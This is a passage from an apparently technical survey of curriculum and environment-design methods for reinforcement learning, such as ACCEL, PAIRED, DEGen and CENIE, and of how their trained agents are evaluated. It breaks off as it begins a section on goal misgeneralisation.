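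The teacher also has to score the level highly enough to keep it when it appears. In the maze experiments in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, robust PLR could score roughly 640,000 random levels per training run (20,000 batches of 32), of which about 64 would be of the rare kind. If the student solves these levels 2% of the time, as it does the key level, it would succeed on its first attempt at only one or two of them. The rest would probably score close to 0 on PVL, MaxMC or MNA and never enter a full buffer.

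Useful levels also become rarer as the level space grows. If each cell is equally likely to be wall or floor, a particular pattern of 13 cells appears at a given spot in one in 8,192 random mazes, and a particular pattern of 23 cells in about one in 8 million.

### How ACCEL edits levels

ACCEL, short for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels, keeps robust PLR's buffer but gets most of its candidates from the buffer itself:

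1. The program fills part of the buffer with initial levels. In the main version these are very easy, such as empty rooms for the maze student and nearly flat ground for a two-legged walker.
2. In each round it decides at random whether to generate a new level or replay a stored one. It chose replay 80% of the time in the mazes and 90% of the time with the walker.
3. If it generates a new level, the student plays it without learning from it. The level enters the buffer if its PVL is high enough.
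4. If it replays a level, the student trains on it. The program then makes a few random changes to a copy. In a maze it adds or removes blocks or moves the goal, and for the walker it raises or lowers settings such as the height of stumps.
5. The student plays the edited copy without learning from it, and the copy enters the buffer if its PVL is high enough.

The method assumes that regret changes smoothly, so that a small edit to a high-regret level usually produces another high-regret level. Useful changes can then accumulate over many edits. Suppose each edit flips one random cell of a 13 × 13 grid, and the teacher keeps only the edits that bring the level closer to a target pattern. If every cell of the pattern starts out wrong, the teacher would need to try about 540 edits on average to complete the 13-cell pattern and about 630 to complete the 23-cell pattern.

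This advantage disappears if the score does not rise until the pattern is complete. A maze with a key and a door can be like this, because the key is useless until the door blocks every other route to the goal.

### ACCEL's results

The table gives the original 2022 results, averaged over 12 test mazes and six types of terrain. A return of 300 is close to the maximum for the walker.

| Teacher | Mazes, success rate | Walker, return |
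|---|---|---|
| Worst-case teacher | 5% | −6 |
| PAIRED | 39% | −3 |
| Domain randomisation | 62% | 61 |
| Robust PLR | 71% | 103 |
| ACCEL, random initial levels | 88% | 141 |
| ACCEL, easy initial levels | 90% | 203 |

Editing explains most of the gain in the mazes. In a separate test with half as much training, replacing the edited levels with an equal number of random ones lowered the success rate from 79% to 58%. With the walker, starting with easy levels added 62 points and editing added 38. Comparing ACCEL with a method that starts with random terrain therefore partly measures the benefit of the easy start.

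ACCEL's students trained on 15 × 15 grids but solved 53% of 51 × 51 mazes, compared with 25% for robust PLR's students. On 101 × 101 mazes, the figures were 8% and 4%. With the walker, ACCEL gradually filled its buffer with terrain as difficult as POET's hardest, using a small fraction of POET's computation. But its students solved only 12% of newly generated terrain of that difficulty, while robust PLR's solved 1%.

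The maze percentages are probably too high. Mediratta and colleagues point out that the ACCEL experiments ran test episodes in several parallel processes, which made short episodes more likely to be counted. In a maze, short episodes are mostly successes, because a failed attempt runs to the step limit. When Mediratta and colleagues tested ACCEL on the same 12 mazes one episode at a time, it averaged 61%, close to the 60% that Cho and colleagues later measured. The bias affected every method the ACCEL researchers tested themselves, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

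Editing works best when small changes alter the difficulty gradually. In Mead and colleagues' Sokoban experiments, an edit could add or remove one box and its storage place. This probably explains why ACCEL with MaxMC did best there, while agents trained with domain randomisation solved none of the test puzzles.

### Why learned generators are hard to train

A trained generator could in principle learn what makes a level useful and apply it to new layouts. But PAIRED's generator receives only one reward after placing dozens of objects, and that reward doesn't indicate which objects mattered. Some blocks lie in parts of the maze that the student never visits, yet the training algorithm reinforces or discourages their placement like the rest. The students also keep changing, so a layout that produced a high reward early in training may produce none later.

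Mediratta and colleagues documented two ways in which PAIRED fails under these conditions, one of which is entropy collapse. A policy's entropy measures how evenly it spreads probability over the available actions, and a generator with very low entropy builds nearly the same level every time. In the mazes, the entropy of PAIRED's generator fell sharply before training ended. When the generator could place up to 60 blocks, its mazes became sparser as training went on.

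The other failure appeared in car racing. Early in training, the generator found tracks on which the antagonist did well and the protagonist did badly. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still could not drive simple round tracks that the antagonist drove easily, although both had trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks. Since simple tracks kept producing a large gap between the two, the generator could keep its reward high without building harder ones.

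### Repairs to PAIRED

To keep the levels varied, Mediratta and colleagues added an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probabilities more evenly. They gave it to the generator and to both students. To help a protagonist that had fallen behind, they added behavioural cloning, which trains one student to imitate another:

protagonist's loss = PPO loss + c × D(antagonist's action probabilities, protagonist's action probabilities)

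Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and c sets how strong the imitation is. In one-way cloning only the protagonist imitates, and in two-way cloning each student imitates the other. The table gives average returns on 20 Formula 1 tracks over ten training runs, and average success rates on the 12 test mazes over five runs.

| Method | Racing | Mazes, trained with 25 blocks | Mazes, trained with 0–60 blocks |
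|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| One-way cloning | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| Two-way cloning | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| Entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| Entropy bonus and one-way cloning | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| Entropy bonus and two-way cloning | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| Best replay method tested | 531 (robust PLR) | 64% (robust PLR) | 61% (ACCEL) |

The entropy bonus helped in all three settings. A very strong bonus would turn the generator into domain randomisation, so some of the gain could come from randomness alone. Randomness cannot explain the whole gain in racing, because domain randomisation averaged only 341 on the same tracks in earlier experiments by Jiang and colleagues.

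Cloning was less dependable. The best version differed in each setting, so a designer would have to try several. Cloning also makes the two students more alike, which shrinks the gap that PAIRED uses to estimate regret. The tuning used three racing tracks and three mazes that are also included in the final averages, which may slightly inflate the best versions' results.

Mediratta and colleagues also replaced PAIRED's generator with ACCEL's random editor, but still scored levels by the gap between the two students. This did worse than the entropy bonus in the mazes. With the walker it beat PAIRED, but changing the source of the levels without changing the score was not enough to beat ACCEL.

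### Building a level during play

Mead and colleagues attacked the credit problem directly. Their method, Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen), does not finish a maze before the student enters it. The student sees only the 5 × 5 square of cells in front of it, so the generator can leave everything else undecided:

1. The student starts at a random position in an unbuilt grid.
2. The generator fills every undecided cell in the student's view. It picks one cell at a time and makes it a wall, floor, the goal, the key or the door.
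3. The student takes one action. If new cells come into view, the generator fills them before the student moves again.
4. At the end, the program scores the student's episode and divides the score among the generator's decisions according to when each part of it arose.

The fourth step is possible because PVL, MaxMC and MNA are averages over the student's steps. Suppose an episode has four steps, which contribute 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.2 before averaging, so the score is 0.8/4 = 0.2. If the generator placed one object before the first step and another before the third, it would receive 0 for the first placement and 0.2 for the second. A generator that builds the whole maze in advance would receive the 0.2 only after its last placement.

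DEGen's generator also doesn't waste decisions on cells the student never sees. Its levels vary more because the student's random choices affect which parts of the maze come into view.

With MNA as the objective on 13 × 13 grids, students trained by a generator that built each maze in advance solved 34% of the plain test mazes and 8% of those that required a key. They did far worse than students trained with domain randomisation, whereas students trained with DEGen did better than those trained with any replay method on both kinds of maze.

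Mead and colleagues then trained students on larger grids but kept the same key-and-door test mazes. All three methods in the table used MNA, and the figures are averages over eight training runs.

| Training grid | PLR | ACCEL | DEGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 × 13 | 84% | 90% | 93% |
| 17 × 17 | 77% | 57% | 78% |
| 21 × 21 | 43% | 31% | 80% |

DEGen and PLR performed about the same at 17 × 17, and DEGen did much better only at 21 × 21. Training on the larger grids used half as many updates as on the 13 × 13 grid, so the first row is not strictly comparable with the others. The results fit the argument about rare levels, since a door is less likely to block every route by chance in a larger maze. ACCEL's steep drop in performance suggests that random edits did not solve this problem either.

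The comparison gave each method the same number of student updates, but not the same amount of time. On the same type of graphics processor, a run in the 13 × 13 key-and-door mazes took nearly 26 hours with DEGen, just under 7 with PLR and just under 6 with ACCEL. Mead and colleagues consider the extra time worthwhile on large grids, where DEGen's best results are much higher. They did not test whether PLR would catch up if it trained for four times as long.

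DEGen also requires knowing which level parameters determine what the student is about to see, which is simple in a grid and much harder in a 3D world. Because the generator acts after the student moves, it can change the level in response to those moves, unlike other teachers. In the T-shaped corridors, it could wait for the student to turn left and then put the goal on the right. MNA's zero score for unsolved levels removes the reward for always doing this, but the usual definition of regret assumes that the teacher fixes the level in advance, which DEGen does not do.

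### Training with few levels

All these teachers are designed for students that can play a practically unlimited number of levels. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) covers the case where the student's interactions with the environment are limited. Its method, SHED, trains a teacher on many students in turn and gives each student only 50 training levels.

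SHED's teacher sees the student's results on 10 to 15 fixed evaluation levels and chooses the settings for its next training level. After the student has trained there, it plays the evaluation levels again. If pᵢ and pᵢ′ are its results on evaluation level i before and after, the teacher's reward is:

reward = Σᵢ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ) − η × (standard deviation of the changes ÷ average change)

The first term is learning progress, measured on levels other than the one the student trained on. If both T-shaped corridors are in the evaluation set, a teacher gains nothing from this term by improving the student on one and making it equally worse on the other. The second term penalises uneven improvement, but it becomes unstable when the average change is near 0. With changes of +0.10 and −0.08, the total improvement is 0.02 and the ratio is about 12.7, so the penalty dominates unless η is tiny.

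Each of the teacher's decisions requires a full round of student training, so real experience is scarce. SHED adds synthetic experience from a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn random noise into realistic data. The model predicts the student's next evaluation results from the student's current results and the teacher's choice of level.

Over five runs in Lunar Lander, the walker and a maze task, SHED's students did better on unseen levels than students trained with domain randomisation, PAIRED or ACCEL. Without the synthetic data, SHED matched ACCEL in Lunar Lander and the mazes but did not beat it. ACCEL was tested outside its usual conditions, since each student received 1,000 updates instead of the 30,000 in ACCEL's original walker experiments.

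Training SHED's teacher took about 2,500 levels. With those included, SHED uses 2,550 levels to train one student, or an average of 300 per student for ten, so it is worth using only when there are many students to train. These counts also leave out the evaluation levels, which each student plays more than 500 times in total.

Li and colleagues prove that a finite set of evaluation levels can represent a student's abilities if small changes to a level cause only small changes in performance. Moving one wall in a maze can break that condition. Even when the condition holds, the set may need to be very large. The walker's terrain has eight settings, and dividing each into three ranges gives 6,561 combinations. SHED used 15 evaluation levels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may become inefficient when the teacher has many settings to choose.

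### When a generator maximises a flawed score

A score that works tolerably for sorting levels can fail badly as a generator's objective. Suppose one random level in 10,000 is a coin-flip, whose PVL never falls. In 640,000 random levels, a teacher would find about 64 coin-flips, enough to fill 1.6% of a 4,000-level buffer. Replay by rank would show them more than 1.6% of the time, but there would still be only about 64 of them. A generator trained to maximize PVL could learn to build coin-flips and then make every level one.

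The same applies to errors in the value function. When the student's predictions are stuck at 0.5, PVL is highest on levels that the student always solves. A filter can select only those that appear by chance, but a generator trained to maximise PVL learns to produce them.

Mead and colleagues compared the scores by training DEGen to maximise each one. With PVL or MaxMC, the students generally did worse than those trained with domain randomisation, and never did better. DEGen succeeded with MNA, so the difficulty of training the generator cannot explain the difference. When PLR had earlier used PVL and MaxMC to filter levels, both were harmless or mildly useful in the plain mazes but harmful in the key-and-door mazes.

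Earlier evidence from ACCEL is weaker. In the mazes, an editor trained to maximise PVL gave a success rate of 74%, compared with 79% for random edits, a difference that could be chance. In a small grid with lava, tuning favoured the trained editor. MNA also has errors, including a high score for coin-flips, but the mazes in which DEGen succeeded had no random outcomes for the generator to exploit.

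### Novelty as a second criterion

A teacher can also favour levels that differ from those the student has already played. This makes the teacher less dependent on one score and helps when a few levels make up most of the buffer. In ACCEL's lava experiments, descendants of ten initial levels made up a much larger share of the top-scoring levels when the buffer was small and received no new random levels. Students trained with that buffer also did worse on test levels.

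The difficulty is deciding when two levels count as different. POET compares the lists of parameters that define each level, but two mazes can differ in dozens of walls that the student never reaches. Enhanced POET compares how a population of agents ranks on each level, which requires training the population. DIPLR, a variant of PLR, compares the student's path through a new level with its paths through the levels in the buffer, and the number of comparisons grows quickly with the size of the buffer.

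Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, measure novelty by whether a level leads the student into unfamiliar situations. Their method, CENIE, works as follows:

1. The program keeps a record of the situations the student has recently met in training and the actions it took in them.
2. It fits a Gaussian mixture to these situation–action pairs. This is a sum of bell-shaped curves that gives a high density p(x) to common pairs and a low density to rare ones.
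3. The student plays a candidate level, which produces n pairs x₁, …, xₙ. The level's novelty is the average of −log p(xₜ) over these pairs.
4. The program ranks the stored levels by novelty and, separately, by estimated regret. It mixes the two resulting sets of replay probabilities:

P_replay = α × P_novelty + (1 − α) × P_regret

A level's novelty is 0.69 if every pair in it has a density of 0.5, and 4.6 if every pair has a density of 0.01. The record has a fixed length, so situations the student has not met for a long time become novel again, which gives the student a chance to relearn lost skills.

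Adding CENIE to robust PLR improved results in seven of eight test mazes. It also raised the success rate in 51 × 51 mazes from under 10% to nearly 50%. Adding CENIE to ACCEL helped in all eight smaller mazes but made little difference in the large one.

In car racing, adding CENIE raised robust PLR's average return from 392 to 553, while DIPLR averaged 499. But the baseline was weak, since robust PLR averaged 531 on the same tracks in Mediratta and colleagues' experiments after a similar amount of training. CENIE clearly helped in Teoh and colleagues' setup, but the size of the gain may depend on that setup.

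### When novelty helps and when it adds noise

Novelty helps most when the regret score keeps selecting the same few levels. After enough visits to the T-shaped corridors, the situations there are familiar, so the corridors have low novelty even though their regret is still 0.5. The novelty term then gives the student more practice in ordinary mazes, where it can still improve. Teoh and colleagues make this argument about stagnation in general, but their experiments did not include levels with known irreducible regret. They did find that, with the walker, ACCEL replayed mostly easy and moderate terrain and CENIE added more of the difficult terrain.

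But novelty is measured without regard to rewards, so an impossible level scores highly if its surroundings are unfamiliar. The coin-flip level is less of a problem for novelty than for PVL or learnability, because the student soon becomes familiar with what is behind both doors. Randomness in what the student sees is a bigger problem. If a wall showed a new random pattern in every episode, levels with that wall could stay novel indefinitely while teaching the student nothing.

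Teoh and colleagues also tried choosing levels by novelty alone. With robust PLR, novelty did better than regret in the mazes and in car racing, where it averaged 465, and about as well as regret with the walker. With ACCEL, it did slightly worse than regret in the mazes and clearly worse with the walker. They suggest that exploration matters more in the mazes, where the only reward comes at the goal, than with the walker, which earns rewards throughout the episode.

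A student that meets a wider range of situations does not necessarily perform better either. With the walker, Teoh and colleagues projected all the situation–action pairs onto a two-dimensional map and counted the occupied cells. Robust PLR covered 43.4% of the map and ACCEL 42.5%, and CENIE raised these figures to 55.3% and 47.6%. The ACCEL students covered less of the map than the PLR students but performed better, probably because ACCEL increased the difficulty of the terrain more gradually.

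In car racing, the total PVL in the buffer was the same or slightly higher with CENIE. Teoh and colleagues interpret this as a sign that novelty helps the teacher find high-regret levels. They also note that value predictions are less reliable in unfamiliar situations, which by itself can raise PVL. Some levels that CENIE adds may therefore have high PVL only because the student's value predictions there are wrong.

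## Measuring whether a curriculum improved the agent

A teacher scores levels during training to decide what the student should practise. Researchers then test the trained student on held-out levels to find out whether the practice helped. This test is usually the only check on the teacher's scoring. If it is noisy, or leaves out the levels the student fails, a bad scoring method can look as good as a reliable one.

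Suppose a teacher's score is close to 0 on every level that requires a key, so the student never learns to use one. If 1% of the test levels require a key, this gap lowers the student's success rate by at most one percentage point, which ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide. If half of them do, it lowers the rate by up to 50 points. The testing procedure can also be flawed, as it was when ACCEL's maze tests over-counted short episodes.

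### Hand-designed mazes

Since PAIRED, the usual test has been a fixed set of roughly 8 to 12 hand-designed mazes. These contain rooms and long corridors that random generators seldom produce, and it is easy to see what each one requires. Rutherford and colleagues object that the choice of mazes is arbitrary, so the average is a weak measure of general performance. The average also does not test a central claim of UED, that students cope with the worst solvable levels.

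The test sets are also small. On a set of 12 mazes, a student that learns to reliably solve one more maze raises its score by 8.3 points. PACE's lead over PLR in Minigrid is equivalent to solving about two more mazes. Researchers have also reused some of the same mazes since 2020, so the methods still in use may be suited to those mazes in particular.

Even a large difference between methods can be uninformative if results vary widely between runs. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), in which the teacher chooses a task together with each level, gives 95% confidence intervals for every hand-designed problem. On one maze problem, a version of robust PLR had an average success rate of 20%, with an interval from 0 to 80%. On several others, all four methods scored 0, so those results can't be used to rank them.

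### The worst few per cent of levels

Rutherford and colleagues' alternative is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure of how badly things go in the worst cases. If W is the α% of test levels on which a student succeeds least often, then:

CVaR at α% = average success rate on the levels in W

The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample 10,000 random levels and keep only solvable ones in the set.
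2. Run the student for ten episodes on each level and select the α% with the lowest success rates.
3. Run the student again on the selected levels and average the new results.

The five example levels show why the test leaves out impossible ones. If a test set had equal numbers of all five, the impossible levels would be the worst fifth, and every student's CVaR at 20% would be 0. Without them, the key levels are the worst quarter, so CVaR at 25% is 0.02. If the student masters the key, its average success rises from 0.505 to 0.75, but its CVaR rises much more, from 0.02 to 0.5. That is the highest CVaR possible here, because no student can average more than 0.5 on the coin-flip levels.

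CVaR is much more sensitive than the average to a few unreliable levels. In single-robot JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues found that Sampling For Learnability led on the worst levels but had almost no lead when α was 100%, which makes CVaR the ordinary average.

However, the test levels come from the same random generator that supplies much of the training. If one random level in 10,000 requires a key, a test of 10,000 levels contains about one such level. Even at α = 1%, that level is only one of the 100 in the average, so CVaR on random levels can't replace a test that deliberately includes unusual structures.

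### Why the worst levels need fresh attempts

The third step corrects a selection bias. Suppose a student's true success rate is 0.5 on every level, and it gets four attempts at each. No level is harder than another, but luck spreads the results out:

| Successes in four attempts | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 6.25% |

The apparent worst quarter consists of all the levels with no successes (6.25% of the total) and enough levels with one success in four attempts to supply the other 18.75%. Its average success rate is (6.25 × 0 + 18.75 × 0.25)/25 ≈ 0.19. These levels are in the group only because the student was unlucky on them, and it would succeed half the time on fresh attempts. Gilewicz and colleagues simulated 2,000 such levels and found an average success rate of 0.19 on the original attempts and 0.49 on fresh ones.

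More attempts per level reduce the bias, but a smaller α increases it. Even with ten attempts per level, a student that solves every level 90% of the time would appear to succeed only 58% of the time on its worst 1% of levels.

The bias can also reverse a ranking. One student might solve every level half the time, while another always solves three-quarters of the levels and solves the rest 30% of the time. Their true CVaRs over the worst quarter of levels are 0.5 and 0.30. With four attempts per level, the first student's estimate falls to 0.19, while the second's stays at about 0.30 because its worst levels are easy to identify. The second student therefore ranks higher, although its true CVaR is lower.

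Gilewicz and colleagues run each student through all the test levels twice. They rank levels using one pass and measure success using the other, then swap the two passes and average the results. This procedure, called cross-fitting, uses every episode in the estimate without scoring a level on the attempts used to select it.

Even with fresh attempts, the selected levels may not be the hardest ones. Suppose the true success rate is 0.4 on a quarter of the levels and 0.6 on the rest, so the true CVaR over the worst quarter is 0.40. After four attempts at each level, more than half of the levels in the apparent worst quarter would be ones with the 0.6 rate. Reusing the same attempts would give a CVaR of 0.20, and fresh attempts would give 0.51. Cross-fitting therefore replaces a large pessimistic error with a smaller optimistic one, and only more attempts can remove the remaining error.

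One robot result suggests that this matters in practice. For a robot trained on uniformly random terrain, Gilewicz and colleagues report an average success rate of 84.5% and a cross-fitted CVaR at 25% of 84.6%. Either the levels were about equally hard, or four attempts were too few to show which were harder.

### Comparing two methods on the same levels

CVaR selects a different set of levels for each student, so it does not show whether one method is better on all levels or each succeeds on different ones. Rutherford and colleagues add a domination comparison, which averages each method's success rate on every test level over its training runs and plots the levels on a grid with one method's rate on each axis. Levels on the diagonal are equally hard for both methods, while on levels to either side, one method succeeds more often.

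The measures can disagree even without noise, as four levels are enough to show:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average | CVaR at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Method B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A and B have the same average, but A does better on three of the four levels and B has a far better worst case. A designer who can tolerate one kind of failure might prefer A, while one who needs some success on every level would choose B.

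Luck also affects the number of levels on which one policy beats another. If two identical policies each get 40 attempts at each level and succeed half the time, each will come out ahead on about 46% of the levels. Their measured success rates will differ by about 9 points on a typical level. Gilewicz and colleagues calculate the difference expected from this kind of luck and report it beside the measured difference. Their calculation covers only luck in individual episodes, so two batches of training runs with the same method could still differ by more.

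### Fourteen curricula on five robots

Gilewicz and colleagues apply these measures to simulated four-legged robots in a benchmark dated October 2026. The robots are the Unitree Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, Boston Dynamics' Spot, and W01-TEK, built at Wrocław University of Science and Technology. Each level sets eight terrain parameters, such as slope and stair height.

The benchmark trains the same PPO student with fourteen curricula:

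- domain randomisation over uniform, easy or mixed-difficulty levels
- the success-driven terrain curriculum from legged-robot practice
- robust PLR, scored by PVL or by learnability
- ACCEL and three variants, with larger edits, with larger edits and learnability, or with learning progress as the score
- PAIRED and three variants, with one-way cloning, two-way cloning or ACCEL's editor in place of the generator

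Each robot had five training runs with each curriculum, for a total of 350. Each run lasted 300 million steps for W01-TEK and a billion for the other robots. The policy could not see the terrain, but the value function received a scan of it during training. PVL could therefore distinguish levels that the policy could not, which makes it less prone to the error that Rutherford and colleagues suspected in JaxNav.

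A robot succeeds if it never falls and finishes far enough from its starting point, relative to its size. Three of the four main test sets each contain 2,048 random levels, at quarter, half and full difficulty respectively. The fourth contains seven kinds of structured terrain that no curriculum uses in training, such as regular stairs, trenches and waves. Some of its upward steps are 8 cm high before scaling for the robot's size, compared with at most 5 cm in training.

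For each robot and test set, Gilewicz and colleagues report a top group, which contains the method with the best average and every method whose average is not significantly lower at the 5% level.

### Different tests, different winners

No method was in all 20 top groups. The terrain curriculum was in 13, ACCEL was in 11, and mixed-difficulty randomisation, which uses no score and does not adapt, was in 7. Uniform randomisation and robust PLR with PVL were in none.

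On Go1, Go2 and Barkour, the best method on random levels was not the best on the held-out structured terrain. The table gives average success rates on both, with the random levels at a quarter of full difficulty.

| Curriculum | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Go2, random | Go2, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomisation | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.0% | 20.4% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
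| Easy randomisation | 61.6% | 38.6% | 33.2% | 23.8% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% | 34.1% | 27.7% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| Robust PLR, PVL | 45.9% | 38.3% | 23.7% | 24.1% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| Robust PLR, learnability | 45.1% | 40.5% | 22.0% | 24.8% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| ACCEL, PVL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 27.8% | 33.4% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| ACCEL, learning progress | 64.0% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 23.0% | 59.0% | 30.1% |
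| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 11.3% | 10.0% | 23.0% | 27.1% |

Easy randomisation matched the terrain curriculum on random levels for all three robots, but it was never in a top group on held-out terrain. Someone who tested only on random levels might conclude that adapting the terrain to the student adds nothing.

The random levels in the table are fairly easy, which favours students that trained on easy terrain, but this does not explain the whole advantage. On Go1's random levels at full difficulty, uniform randomisation succeeded 3.9% of the time, even though it trained on exactly this distribution. Easy randomisation succeeded 13.2% of the time and the terrain curriculum 19.1%. Students did better on the hard levels when they started with levels they could learn from than when they practised on the hard levels directly.

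Several comparisons better isolate the effect of level choice. Robust PLR with PVL selects from the same random levels that uniform randomisation uses, and it performed significantly better than uniform randomisation on random levels for Go1 and Barkour, but not for the other robots. Replacing PVL with learnability left Barkour's random-level result about the same and raised its held-out result from 37.0% to 45.2%. When learning progress replaced PVL in ACCEL, Go1's success rate rose from 53.7% to 64.0% on random levels but fell from 45.1% to 40.4% on held-out terrain.

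The results also depended on the robot. PAIRED with two-way cloning had the best average on all four of Spot's test sets, but with Go2 it succeeded on only 0.2% of random levels at a quarter of full difficulty. On those levels, the four robots other than Spot ranked the methods in broadly similar order, while Spot's ranking was unrelated to theirs or partly reversed.

Gilewicz and colleagues also increase one terrain feature at a time until a student succeeds only half the time, which helps explain the averages. For W01-TEK, nearly every method handled the roughest ground and the steepest descents in the training range. The methods differed on upward stairs, where the limit was 4 cm for uniform randomisation and 5 cm, the highest step tested, for ACCEL and the terrain curriculum. For Go2 and Spot, no method reached 50% success on even the smallest gap tested.

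### How far to trust the top groups

A method can be in the top group without having a high success rate. On W01-TEK's random levels at a quarter difficulty, the best method reached 91.2%. PAIRED with two-way cloning averaged only 70.3%, but it was in the top group because its runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 26.4 points) that five were too few to establish a difference from the best method. Easy randomisation averaged 90.2% and was excluded because its shortfall, though small, was consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. In some Go2 runs the agent never learned to walk, which also enlarged the top groups there.

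The significance tests also have no correction for the number of comparisons. Comparing the leader with 13 other methods on 20 robot and level sets takes 260 tests. If all the methods were equally good, a 5% threshold would still produce about 13 apparent differences, and probably more because each test involves the highest scorer. The counts of 13 and 11 therefore do not establish that the terrain curriculum is better than ACCEL.

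Some success rates also have a maximum well below 100%. Commands to turn can keep a robot from getting far enough away to count as a success, so even a robot that obeyed perfectly would succeed on only about 70% of Go1's levels. The leading methods scored 62% to 64%, so they had little room to differ.

The benchmark implements Sampling For Learnability as robust PLR with learnability as the score. The original method rebuilds its buffer from thousands of fresh random levels. The benchmark's version omits this step, so its results are better evidence about the score than about the full method. The terrain curriculum and the learning-progress method are also adaptations. All results apply to one PPO student and a fixed training budget, and the students on Go1 and Barkour were still improving when training ended.

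### What counts as equal training

Two methods can have the same budget by one measure and very different budgets by another. These are the costs of one Go1 run on an Nvidia H100 processor in Gilewicz and colleagues' benchmark:

| Curriculum | Simulated steps | Steps used to train the student | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomisation | 1,000 million | 1,000 million | 0.7 |
| ACCEL | 1,000 million | 786 million | 0.7 |
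| PAIRED | 2,000 million | 1,000 million | 1.3 |

ACCEL's scoring episodes count towards its budget, so its student trains on about a fifth less data. PAIRED's budget excludes the antagonist's steps, so PAIRED gets twice as much simulation as the others. It still did poorly outside Spot. Under *JaxUED*'s rule, which counts both students' steps, the protagonist would have had half as much training.

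Comparing methods after the same number of policy updates, rather than the same number of environment steps, favours methods that score many levels. In single-robot JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues report about 42 minutes per run for domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL, and 46 minutes for Sampling For Learnability. Robust PLR took 84 minutes and robust ACCEL 98, because both discard the episodes they use to score new levels. A comparison that gives only the number of policy updates leaves out this extra time, which may determine whether a method is practical.

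### Tuning and weak baselines

The more settings a method has, the more chances researchers have to find a lucky combination, especially if they choose settings by looking at the final test levels. Giving every method the same number of tuning runs does not fully solve this, since a method with many settings may need more runs to work properly. Rutherford and colleagues trained every method with the PPO settings they had tuned for domain randomisation, the simplest baseline. This gave the baseline its best chance, though another teacher might have benefited from different settings.

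Domain randomisation often does well. Gilewicz and colleagues cite *JaxUED* as finding it a strong baseline in 2D tasks. Rutherford and colleagues also found that it did well in four-robot JaxNav and in Minigrid mazes with fewer walls. They attribute the Minigrid result to the simple movements there, which leave obstacles as the main source of difficulty. In JaxNav, where steering is also difficult, Sampling For Learnability kept its lead even when they halved the maximum number of obstacles.

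The contrast with the quadruped results probably depends on how many random levels a student can solve. In single-robot JaxNav, students solved most random levels, so uniform sampling gave them plenty of successes to learn from. On full-difficulty terrain, no method exceeded 5% with Go2, Barkour or Spot. An adaptive method can beat uniform randomisation there just by showing the student easier levels, so a fair comparison needs a non-adaptive baseline that also samples easier levels.

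### Small gains in MuJoCo

Tests in other physics simulations also showed modest gains. *Beyond Discrete Environments* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods on six simulated bodies in the physics engine MuJoCo, including an ant, a swimmer and a humanoid. The teachers could change gravity (or, for the swimmer, the fluid's viscosity) and motor strength by up to 30%. The students used Soft Actor-Critic, a learning algorithm that reuses old experience, instead of PPO.

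The table averages the published results over the six bodies. A score of 1 corresponds to the best average return on the unmodified body. CLUTR is a version of PAIRED whose generator works with a compressed description of levels that was learned in advance.

| Method | Motors −22% | Motors −45%, gravity +11% | Motors −45%, gravity +33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
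| PLR | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Robust PLR | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| ACCEL | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| PAIRED | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| REPAIRED | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| CLUTR | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.21 |

ACCEL had the highest average in every column, but its lead over domain randomisation was only 0.02 to 0.10. PAIRED did worse than domain randomisation in nearly every case, and CLUTR did worse in every case. Chang and colleagues say the gains from regret-based methods were smaller than they expected. Each method had five training runs, but the result tables give no error bars, so it is unclear which differences exceed the variation between runs.

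The easiest test, a 22% reduction in motor strength, was also within the training range, because the teachers could reduce strength by up to 30%. Chang and colleagues describe it as slightly outside that range. The two harder tests did go beyond the range, and the methods differed more on them.

Chang and colleagues also tracked gravity and motor strength in the training levels and found no clear trend under any method, including ACCEL. A steady increase in the difficulty of those settings therefore cannot explain ACCEL's lead.

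## Rare levels and goal misgeneralisation

An agent that fails on held-out levels may lack a skill, like a robot that falls on unfamiliar stairs, or it may be using its skills for the wrong purpose. A low success rate does not distinguish between the two. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied the second kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

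Suppose a mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. It may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese, and its training results would look almost the same either way. If it has learned to go to the corner, it will still find an efficient route there when the cheese is somewhere else.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the definition beyond reinforcement learning and require that the agent could still achieve the intended goal. A mouse that cannot find its way through the new maze therefore does not count as a case of goal misgeneralisation. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain that the distinction between incompetence and a wrong goal matters because making an agent more competent may leave a wrong goal unchanged or help the agent pursue it more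 effectively.

### Why average return hardly penalises the wrong goal

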